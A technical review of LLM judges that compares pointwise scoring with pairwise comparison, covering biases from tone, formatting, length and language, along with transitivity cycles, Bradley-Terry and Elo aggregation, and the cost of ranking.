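A coarse score may resist distractors because it misses small differences of every kind. Suppose a judge would score two answers 5.7 and 5.9 on a fine scale, and a confident tone adds 0.5 to the first. In a direct comparison, the judge would now prefer the first answer instead of the second. Rounded to whole numbers, both answers score 6 with or without the confident tone. But a real half-point improvement to the first answer would also go unnoticed.

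The way the researchers count flips also favours scoring. If the rewritten answer's score rises to equal its rival's, the judge has responded to the distractor, but the researchers don't count a flip. Pairwise judges almost never declare a tie, so almost any change in their verdicts counts as a flip.

The paper defines a pointwise tie as two identical scores, but it also describes the scores as weighted means, which almost never match exactly. Ties in 85% to 93% of pairs therefore suggest that the researchers rounded the means or used the most likely score, though the paper mentions neither. If they did, the ties show only that the distractor had a small effect, and the unrounded scores could still favour the assertive answer in most pairs.

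Some of the answers may not have been as well matched as the design requires. In one of the paper's examples, a rule forbids the words "yes" and "no". The original answer, about Arctic weather, obeys the rule, but the assertive version uses "no" twice. A judge should therefore prefer the original, and a tie would be a mistake. If such slips were common, some of the pointwise ties would be cases where the judge missed a flaw.

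The MT-Bench experiment also lacks a neutral rewrite for comparison, which makes its flip rates hard to interpret, because a harmless change might also flip some verdicts. The pairwise flip rates are almost identical for three quite different distractors (35.5% for assertiveness, 35.2% for wordiness and 34.9% for flattery), possibly because any rewrite by o3-mini improves a weak model's prose enough to change close verdicts. Some verdicts also change when the answers stay the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI judges repeated comparisons 50 times, and 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question. That study sampled at temperature 1, so random variation should be smaller in the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, who used the judge's probabilities.

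Flip rates measure stability, and a stable judge can be wrong. For example, a judge that scores every answer 5 never flips. Tripathi and colleagues state that the MT-Bench test doesn't measure accuracy. Their pointwise ranking was steadier than the pairwise one, but before any rewriting it had put GPT-4, the strongest of the six models, in the bottom three.

The test with broken rules partly addresses these doubts. The pointwise judges could tell answers that followed the rules from answers that didn't, so their scores were sensitive to at least some differences between answers.

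### LLMBar and the comparative trap

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) found that the better format depends on the kind of pair. It used LLMBar, a benchmark by Zeng and colleagues that tests whether a judge notices when an answer departs from the user's instructions. The adversarial part of LLMBar has 319 pairs, each with one answer that follows the instructions and another that doesn't but looks better on the surface. In one pair, the user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The good answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the flawed one lists nine uses of AI in medicine, finance and elsewhere.

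The table compares accuracy on LLMBar with accuracy on ordinary answers, from the first turn of MT-Bench and the chat part of RewardBench.

| Judge | MT-Bench: pointwise / pairwise | RewardBench chat: pointwise / pairwise | LLMBar: pointwise / pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% / 61% | 76% / 88% | 52% / 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% / 67% | 92% / 96% | 78% / 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% / 68% | 89% / 96% | 83% / 78% |
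| GPT-4o | 52% / 69% | 90% / 94% | 88% / 86% |

All four judges did better with comparison on the ordinary answers and with scoring on LLMBar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 36% on LLMBar is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the attractive but flawed answers must have misled it.

The researchers read the scores differently on different datasets, which exaggerates the reversal. On MT-Bench they used the score the judge wrote, which produces many ties, but on the other two datasets they used the weighted mean. GPT-4o's pairwise lead is 17 points on MT-Bench but under 4 on RewardBench chat. The smaller lead is close to the 4.0 points that Wang and colleagues found on ordinary chat, also using the mean. The datasets differ in other ways, but ties probably account for much of the 17-point lead.

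The weighted-mean results on LLMBar also bear on the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues. Weighted means rarely tie, and ties don't improve a judge's result on LLMBar, so a coarse scale can't explain why scoring did better on that benchmark. Seeing both answers together does seem to make weaker judges more vulnerable to a misleading one.

That weakness almost disappears in GPT-4o, the strongest judge. Its 1.9-point gap on LLMBar is six pairs out of 319, which could easily be chance. On RewardBench, which takes most of its trick cases from LLMBar, Wang and colleagues found GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts only 0.4 points behind its mean scores.

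On MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B was 12.6 points more accurate with pointwise scoring than with pairwise comparison, while the other judges were more accurate with pairwise comparison. Its LLMBar result is unclear because the paper reports its pairwise accuracy as 48.6% in one table and 61.4% in another. Its pointwise accuracy is also 61.4%.

### Judging each answer before comparing them

Jeong and colleagues suspected that a judge shown two answers concentrates on whatever is easiest to compare, as people sometimes do when they choose between complicated options. Their remedy, called PrePair, has two steps:

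1. The judge sees one answer at a time and writes a short evaluation of it, without knowing about the other.
2. The judge then sees both answers with their evaluations and picks the better one.

On LLMBar, PrePair raised pairwise accuracy from 36% to 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 41% to 54% for Claude 3 Haiku, from 68% to 78% for GPT-4o-mini and from 78% to 81% for GPT-4. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. The paper reports an average improvement of 24.48% over six judges, relative to each judge's starting accuracy. The average gain is about 11 percentage points, or 9 if the higher figure for Llama-3.1-8B is correct.

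A control experiment shows that evaluating each answer separately matters more than the extra writing. The judge wrote the same kind of evaluation for each answer, but with both answers in view. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 38% accuracy and GPT-4o-mini 69%. Asking for ordinary step-by-step reasoning before the comparison lowered accuracy for both models and for GPT-4o.

PrePair isn't clearly better than pointwise judging, though. On LLMBar, it beat pointwise judging for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B, matched it for GPT-4o-mini, and fell about 2 points short for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, it kept most of pairwise judging's lead over pointwise judging, but scored 3.1 points lower than ordinary pairwise judging for GPT-4o-mini and 2.6 points lower for GPT-4. It also needs an extra call to evaluate each answer, although a researcher can reuse that evaluation when comparing the answer with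 many others.

Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the flawed answer but chose it anyway. This suggests that the judge often identifies the flaw but gives it too little weight. The prompt already made instruction-following the top priority, so stating that criterion more clearly might not help.

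The researchers did this checking themselves, and their published example is debatable. The task was to write a witty headline summarising an article about spinach and intelligence. "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?" was labelled the better headline, but the judge chose one with a pun that states the finding directly. Many readers might agree with the judge, so some of the 100 "wrong" verdicts may be reasonable disagreements with the label.

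*FairJudge* describes a different remedy, training a judge on the same items in both formats and rewarding it when its scores and choices agree. This should reduce contradictions between the formats but not necessarily bias, because a judge that prefers confident answers in both formats is still consistent.

### When the answers are in different languages

Language can also act as a distractor. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested seven pairwise judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on 11,478 exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 other languages. The judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer, and the prompt told it to disregard the language. If the answers are in different languages, the preference for English is

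English preference = accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when the incorrect answer is in English

A judge that ignores language scores 0, and one that always picks the English answer scores 100. Most judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English, but they varied when the question was in the other language. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere, still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, a model trained for multilingual judging, usually favoured the other language.

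One explanation is that judges prefer familiar text. Familiarity can be measured by perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to the model. For M-Prometheus, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between an answer's relative perplexity and the judge's preference for it. A statistical model made better predictions when it included the language, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Familiarity is therefore only part of the explanation, although perplexity is hard to measure cleanly for short exam answers.

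The study didn't test scoring, so it can't show that comparison makes language bias worse. Earlier work that it cites found that pointwise judges also give lower scores to answers in less common languages. Comparison may even be safer when both answers are in the same language. A constant penalty for Swahili, like a judge's general severity, cancels out between two Swahili answers but makes a fixed threshold harder to reach. In *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues found large language-dependent biases in pointwise scores that checks of pairwise accuracy miss. A single threshold led to very different acceptance rates across languages.

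### Formatting, length and loudness with newer judges

Newer judges still respond to distractors, but they don't all respond to the same ones. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five pairwise judges 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The table shows the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one, and the same measure for padded answers about 2.8 times as long as the originals.

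| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for padding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for every judge except GPT-4o. On separate pairs where the longer answer was more complete, all five judges chose it at least 88% of the time, so Claude Sonnet 4's slight preference against padding didn't stop it from choosing more complete answers.

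These tests used only pairwise prompts. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested both pairwise and pointwise prompts, but on speech instead of text. The researchers changed one property of a recording at a time and asked six judges, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to assess its quality or naturalness. Some changes affected the judgments only in comparisons. One judge, UniSRM, gave 86% of clips the same score after the researchers added a second of silence at each end, but it almost always rejected the padded clip in a direct comparison.

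SpeechJudge-BTRM, a pointwise judge that scores each clip on a continuous scale, also gave significantly lower scores to clips with added silence. UniSRM's apparent resistance to silence may therefore have come from its coarser five-point scale.

Scoring can also be the more biased format, even though it often reduces the effects of distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored padded clips about half a point higher on a ten-point scale but did not favor them in comparisons. The speaker's emotion significantly affected the scores of four of the five pointwise judges.

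None of these studies uses a judge released in 2025 or 2026 to test how distractors affect both formats on text. GPT-4o's small gap on LLMBar suggests that comparison's extra vulnerability shrinks as judges improve, but the speech results leave this uncertain.

### Agreeing with people and judging correctly

Distractors also influence human raters. Tripathi and colleagues note that their judges' biases resemble those Hosking and colleagues found in people, who respond to an assertive tone. A judge that shares these biases can agree with human raters more often than an unbiased judge does.

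Suppose each of 100 pairs contains a correct answer and an incorrect one that sounds more confident, and people choose the correct answer in 60 of them. A judge that always chooses the correct answer agrees with people on only 60 pairs, while a judge that makes the same 40 mistakes as people agrees with them on all 100.

In the speech study, Huo and colleagues asked 15 listeners to compare some of the same clips as the judges. The table shows how often each group preferred the altered clip, counting a tie as half a preference.

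| Alteration | People | Average of five judges | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 61% | 58% | 54–62% |
| Same meaning in fuller wording | 55% | 71% | 57–85% |
| Happy instead of neutral delivery | 41% | 53% | 47–60% |
| Sad instead of neutral delivery | 22% | 40% | 33–56% |

A judge's bias raises its agreement with people only to the extent that they share it. People favoured the louder clip about as often as the judges did, although turning up the volume doesn't improve the speech. A judge that ignored loudness would therefore be more correct but would agree less with these listeners. The judges preferred fuller wording much more strongly than people did, so reducing that preference should bring the judges closer to both the people and the intended criterion.

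MT-Bench's labels are people's votes on ordinary answers, so a judge can gain agreement by sharing the voters' taste in style. On LLMBar, a judge gains agreement by noticing that an attractive answer didn't do what the user asked. A judge may notice style more when it sees two answers side by side, which could partly explain both comparison's lead over scoring on MT-Bench and its weakness on LLMBar. Researchers could test this by rewriting both answers in each MT-Bench pair in the same style, collecting new votes, and checking whether comparison's lead shrinks.

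## Consistency checks across many comparisons: cycles, combined rankings and cost

A judge can agree with people on most pairs and still fail to produce a usable ranking, because its verdicts on different pairs may contradict each other. Suppose a judge compares answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and picks whichever wins on two of the three.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
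| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

An LLM judge comparing three answers in pairs might prefer A to B for accuracy and brevity, B to C for accuracy and clarity, and C to A for clarity and brevity. These verdicts form a cycle, so no ranking fits all three. The cycle comes from weighting different qualities in different pairs, not from random error. A judge is transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

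Scores from one pointwise run can't form a cycle. If A's score is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. A researcher who rescored the answers for every pair could still get cycles, because each answer would no longer have a single score. Counting close scores as ties can also cause a milder contradiction. If any gap under 0.5 is a tie, an answer that scores 7.4 ties with one that scores 7.0 and one that scores 7.8, but the 7.8 answer beats the 7.0 answer.

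Transitivity doesn't make a judge accurate. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle.

### How often cycles appear

Comparing three answers in pairs, without ties, has eight possible combinations of verdicts. Two of them are cycles, so a judge that chooses at random produces a cycle 25% of the time. If the judge picks the better answer in each pair with probability p, independently, the rate is p(1 − p), which is 16% when p is 0.8 and 9% when p is 0.9.

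*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine-learning conference ICML, is the main study of the problem. It used the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by pairwise comparison, with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. The judges saw each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. The table shows how often the verdicts on three models' answers to a prompt were inconsistent. In the first figure, a preference between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie. The second has almost no ties, so nearly all the inconsistencies it includes are true cycles.

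| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (far apart) | 4.0% / 0.2% | 21.4% / 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.0% / 1.2% | 22.5% / 0.2% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0% / 1.0% | 22.9% / 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (close together) | 8.4% / 2.9% | 20.9% / 2.0% |

Most of the inconsistencies involve ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. True cycles are rare even for GPT-3.5-Turbo, although swapping the answers affected its verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. A low cycle rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge is good. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suspect that once averaging cancels GPT-3.5-Turbo's position bias, other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, produce a consistent order.

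Position bias explains nearly all of GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistencies on the closest group. On 217 prompts, all three of its verdicts stayed the same when the answer order was swapped, and only one of those prompts had an inconsistency, compared with 67 of the other 588. The paper concludes that the judge's reasoning is partly non-transitive, but one prompt is weak evidence for that. Asking for written reasoning raised the number of prompts with stable verdicts to 301, but it also raised the inconsistencies from 68 to 153. One possible reason is that a judge puts nearly all its probability on one answer after writing out its reasons. If its choice then flips with the order, the two probabilities average close to 50%, which counts as a tie. Such ties can't be the whole reason, because inconsistencies also rose from 23 to 47 without the tie rule.

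Cycle rates from different studies are hard to compare. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It excludes groups of three in which two verdicts already rule out a cycle, which raises the rates. The share of documents with at least one cycle also depends on how many answers are compared. Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), found average violation rates of 0.8% to 4.1% on SummEval, yet 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle. Sixteen summaries contain 560 groups of three, so even a 1% rate would mean five or six cycles per article on average.

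Counting cycles can also exaggerate a single mistake. If a judge orders ten answers perfectly except that it prefers the worst to the best, that one verdict creates eight three-answer cycles, one for each answer in between. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* avoids this by counting the fewest verdicts that would have to change to give a valid order. In this example, that number is one.

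### Do inconsistent verdicts ruin a ranking?

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that most inconsistencies do little harm because they occur between items of nearly equal quality. They had six judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, compare 200 school reading texts for ease of understanding and 200 student essays for quality. When they recorded a tie for any pair whose verdict changed when the order was swapped, they found no true cycles. Nearly all the inconsistencies they did find were chains of ties, in which A ties with B and B with C, but A and C differ. Such chains can be sensible, since two differences too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one.

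The small Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the reading-text pairs when the two texts were swapped, and its verdicts were inconsistent in 27% of groups of three. GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict on 78% of pairs and was inconsistent in about 11% of groups. Yet their final rankings correlated similarly with the human ranking, at 0.676 and 0.691 respectively. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on pairs that people had ranked far apart, but only 0.25 with consistency on close pairs.

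The correlation between inconsistency in groups of three and ranking accuracy was −0.61, which was not statistically significant. Brocai and Becker treat this as a reason not to choose judges by transitivity, but with only 12 data points, the test could easily miss a useful relationship. They acknowledge that close pairs matter more on a leaderboard of similar models.

Human raters also disagree more often on the comparisons that make LLM judges inconsistent. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed training examples that caused inconsistent preferences and trained a judge on the rest, which cut its non-transitivity by 13.8%. Human raters agreed with each other on 34.4% of the discarded examples and 52.6% of those kept.

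But noise on close pairs may not explain all the inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a stricter property. If a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, it should prefer A to C at least 70% of the time. For every model and dataset tested, violations were larger than independent noise around any single ranking could produce. A mixture of rankings, such as one for each of the three criteria in the opening example, would fit better. One of the datasets consists of moral dilemmas, so the result may not carry over to judging text quality.

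### Bradley-Terry scores, win rates and Elo

The Bradley-Terry model turns a set of verdicts into one ranking by giving each item a strength s and assuming that

P(A beats B) = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

The fitted strengths are the ones that make the observed results most probable. With these strengths, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number, counting a tie as half a win.

Suppose a judge compares four models, but only in three of the six possible pairs, with four prompts per pair. A beats B 3–1, B beats C 3–1, and D beats C 3–1. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so we can set C's strength to 1. B beat C three times as often as it lost, so B's strength is 3. By the same reasoning, D's is 3 and A's is 9. As a check, B's expected wins are 4 × 3/12 against A plus 4 × 3/4 against C, or 4 in total, which matches its actual wins. The strengths also predict results for pairs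 the judge never compared. A should beat C 90% of the time and D 75% of the time.

Win rates give a different ranking, with A and D tied for first place at 75%, B at 50% and C at 25%. D looks as good as A because D faced only the weakest opponent. Bradley-Terry corrects for opponents' strength, which matters when the comparisons are incomplete. In a full round-robin, where every item meets every other equally often, both methods produce the same order. In an experiment by Liusie, Raina and others, cited by Xiong and colleagues, the two methods were almost identical with all comparisons, and Bradley-Terry was slightly better with a subset.

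The model always returns a ranking, even when the verdicts don't support one. If A beats B 3–1, B beats C 3–1 and C beats A 3–1, all three strengths are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. A researcher would notice the cycle only by comparing these predictions with the actual results. The model also gives an item that wins every comparison an infinite best-fitting strength. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) avoids this by adding a small penalty for extreme strengths.

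Elo, a rating system from chess, uses the same curve on a different scale. An item rated 1200 should beat one rated 1100 about 64% of the time, and A's ninefold strength over C in the example equals a lead of 382 points. The traditional method updates the ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. Suppose A and B both start at 1000 and K is 32. A wins the first comparison and rises to 1016, while B falls to 984. A's expected result in the second comparison is 0.546, so when it loses, it drops 17.5 points to 998.5, and B rises to 1001.5. Each has won once, but B is ahead because it won more recently. Reversing the order of the two results would put A ahead.

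This makes sense for chess players, whose ability changes, but not for a fixed model or a finished text. *am-ELO* (2025) and *GenAI Arena* (2024) therefore fit all the results at once, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and report the strengths on the Elo scale. The fit can also estimate each judge's reliability, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) uses these estimates to combine verdicts from several LLM judges.

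### One fixed baseline or many opponents

To save judge calls, the benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with one baseline model and rank the models by win rate. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested how much the choice of baseline matters by using each of 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 lists, and on average 61% of models had the same rank in any two lists. These figures overstate the differences between the lists, since swapping two neighbouring models changes both their ranks.

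They then ran a round-robin, fitted Bradley-Terry scores and compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. "Length control" is a statistical correction for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Method | Spearman: plain / length control | Kendall: plain / length control |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0.814 / 0.950 | 0.632 / 0.821 |
| Round-robin | 0.854 / 0.964 | 0.684 / 0.863 |

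Twenty models form 190 pairs, so the Kendall figures can be converted into the number of pairs that each ranking puts in the wrong order. Adding opponents through the round-robin reduces that number from 35 to 30 without length control and from 17 to 13 with it. Correcting for length bias helps far more, reducing the number from 35 to 17 with the fixed baseline.

In a full round-robin, average win rates would give the same order as Bradley-Terry, so the gain must come from the extra comparisons, ten times as many as with a fixed baseline. Xu, Ruis and colleagues also tested a tournament that places each new model by comparing it mostly with models of similar strength. For 20 models, it needs 65 pairings instead of 190, and without length control it agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the full round-robin did.

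Rankings can depend on the baseline even if the judge is perfectly transitive. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 baselines with five newer judges and 750 prompts. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, beat all the others on about 500 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compare. When DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, the Kendall correlation between its ranking and the human one was 0.32 with o3 as the baseline and 0.58 with Qwen3 32B, the best choice. Models in the middle of the ranking generally made better baselines than those at either end.

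Even with a good baseline, many comparisons are uninformative. The study estimates that it takes 617 informative comparisons to detect a model that wins 55% of them. With o3 as the baseline, only 45% of comparisons are informative, so this would take 1,372 prompts, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has.

### Sorting and the cost of large sets

Sorting algorithms save calls to the judge by inferring some verdicts. After the judge prefers A to B and B to C, the program places A above C without comparing them. If the judge would prefer C to A, the final order depends on which pairs the program checked. Starting with A–B and B–C gives A, B, C, while starting with B–C and C–A gives B, C, A.

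Mistakes between similar items move them only a few places, but other mistakes can move an item much further. For example, a program might insert the best output into a sorted list of 100 by first comparing it with the middle one. If the judge wrongly prefers the middle one, the program searches only the lower half, and the best output ends up in the bottom 50.

One remedy from sorting theory is to repeat each comparison, as in the merge sort described in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017). For a fixed chance of error, the number of comparisons grows roughly as N(log N)⁴ instead of N log N. The method assumes that errors can differ between repetitions, but an LLM judge often repeats the same wrong verdict. Even so, *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) sorted search results using an LLM's pairwise comparisons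 and reports robust performance without guaranteed transitivity.

The table gives the number of calls needed to rank N outputs, with each compared pair judged in both orders. The last row uses 10 opponents per output and a Bradley-Terry fit. In the exam study by Xiong and colleagues, this was nearly as accurate as using 40 opponents.

| Method | 10 outputs | 100 outputs | 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
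| Pointwise scoring | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| All pairs | 90 | 9,900 | 999,000 |
| Merge sort, worst case | 50 | 1,146 | 17,954 |
| Ten opponents each | 90 (all pairs) | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Each pairwise call also contains two outputs, so sorting 1,000 of them can mean processing about 36 times as much text as scoring them. Comparing all pairs is practical for 10 outputs but rarely for 1,000. At that size, comparing outputs with random opponents takes fewer calls than a worst-case sort, and no single wrong verdict can put an output in the wrong half of the list. These comparisons can also all run at the same time, whereas a sort needs some verdicts before it can choose the next pair. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (2025) argues that, when sorting, grouping calls and reusing earlier verdicts can matter more than minimising comparisons.

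### When scores and choices disagree

A judge may give A an 8 and B a 7, then choose B when it sees them together. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard questions, using a five-point scale and pairwise verdicts in both orders. They counted a conflict whenever the scores and the choice didn't match, including when only one was a tie. They also reported what share of five-answer sets contained an inconsistent group of three. The arrows show the effect of their correction.

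| Judge | Score conflicts with choice | Inconsistent sets of five | Verdict matches label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

To score a response, TrustJudge prompts the judge for a rating out of 100 and takes the probability-weighted mean of the possible ratings. To compare two responses, it combines the judge's probabilities from both presentation orders before picking an outcome, instead of recording a tie whenever the winner changes with the order.

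The correction works largely by removing ties, which improves the results on all three measures. A five-point scale produces many equal scores, and each one conflicts with any choice of a winner. Brocai and Becker cite the study as finding that ties cause 85% to 90% of transitivity violations. A set of five also contains ten groups of three, so Llama-3.1-70B's 15.2% would correspond to under 2% of groups if violations were independent. The better match with the human-checked labels is useful evidence, but that comparison counts a tie as wrong whenever the label has a winner.

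After the correction, about 15% to 29% of pairs still conflict. Consistency alone can't settle which verdict to trust in these pairs. The comparison may have revealed an error in A that the judge missed when it scored A alone, or the judge may have preferred B only because B sounds more confident.

### Adding a third option

Rankings can also contradict each other when the set of options changes. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama-3 judges rank answers A, B and C, then replaced C with D and checked whether the order of A and B reversed. The order reversed in 7.1% of cases for the 70B judge and 10.5% for the 8B judge when the replaced answer came last in the prompt, and in 13.5% and 17.0% when that answer came first.

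Each list is transitive, so it can't contain a cycle on its own. The rates were higher with the replaced answer in first place, possibly because these models read from left to right and the first answer can affect how they process both of the others. The experiment kept A and B in the same order but didn't include a neutral change, such as rewording C, so some of the reversals may have occurred because A and B were nearly tied and any change would have reversed them.

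Pairwise prompts avoid this effect because the third answer isn't in the prompt, but the effect can return when the verdicts are combined into a ranking. Suppose A beats B in 6 of 10 comparisons, so A ranks first when they are the only two answers. A third answer, C, then beats A 8–2 and loses to B 8–2. B now has 12 wins and A has 8, so B ranks above A even though A still wins 6 of their 10 direct comparisons.

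### Which uses need a score

Some decisions depend only on the order of the items, such as choosing the best of several replies, building training pairs of better and worse answers, sorting search results or ranking models on a leaderboard. For these, it doesn't matter whether the top item is excellent or merely the least bad.

Other decisions depend on how good each output is against a fixed standard. Examples are blocking unsafe replies, setting a pass mark, tracking a product's quality from month to month and deciding whether to reject every candidate. Bradley-Terry strengths can't provide such a standard on their own, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged.

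Comparisons can show whether an item meets a standard if the set includes items of known quality. Xiong and colleagues placed exam questions of known and unknown difficulty on one scale by including them all in one network of comparisons, and suggest that exam boards could compare new questions with an existing bank. A school could include essays that examiners had already placed at the pass mark, and pass the essays that rank above them. This requires human scores for the reference items, and the judge has to compare new items with them accurately.
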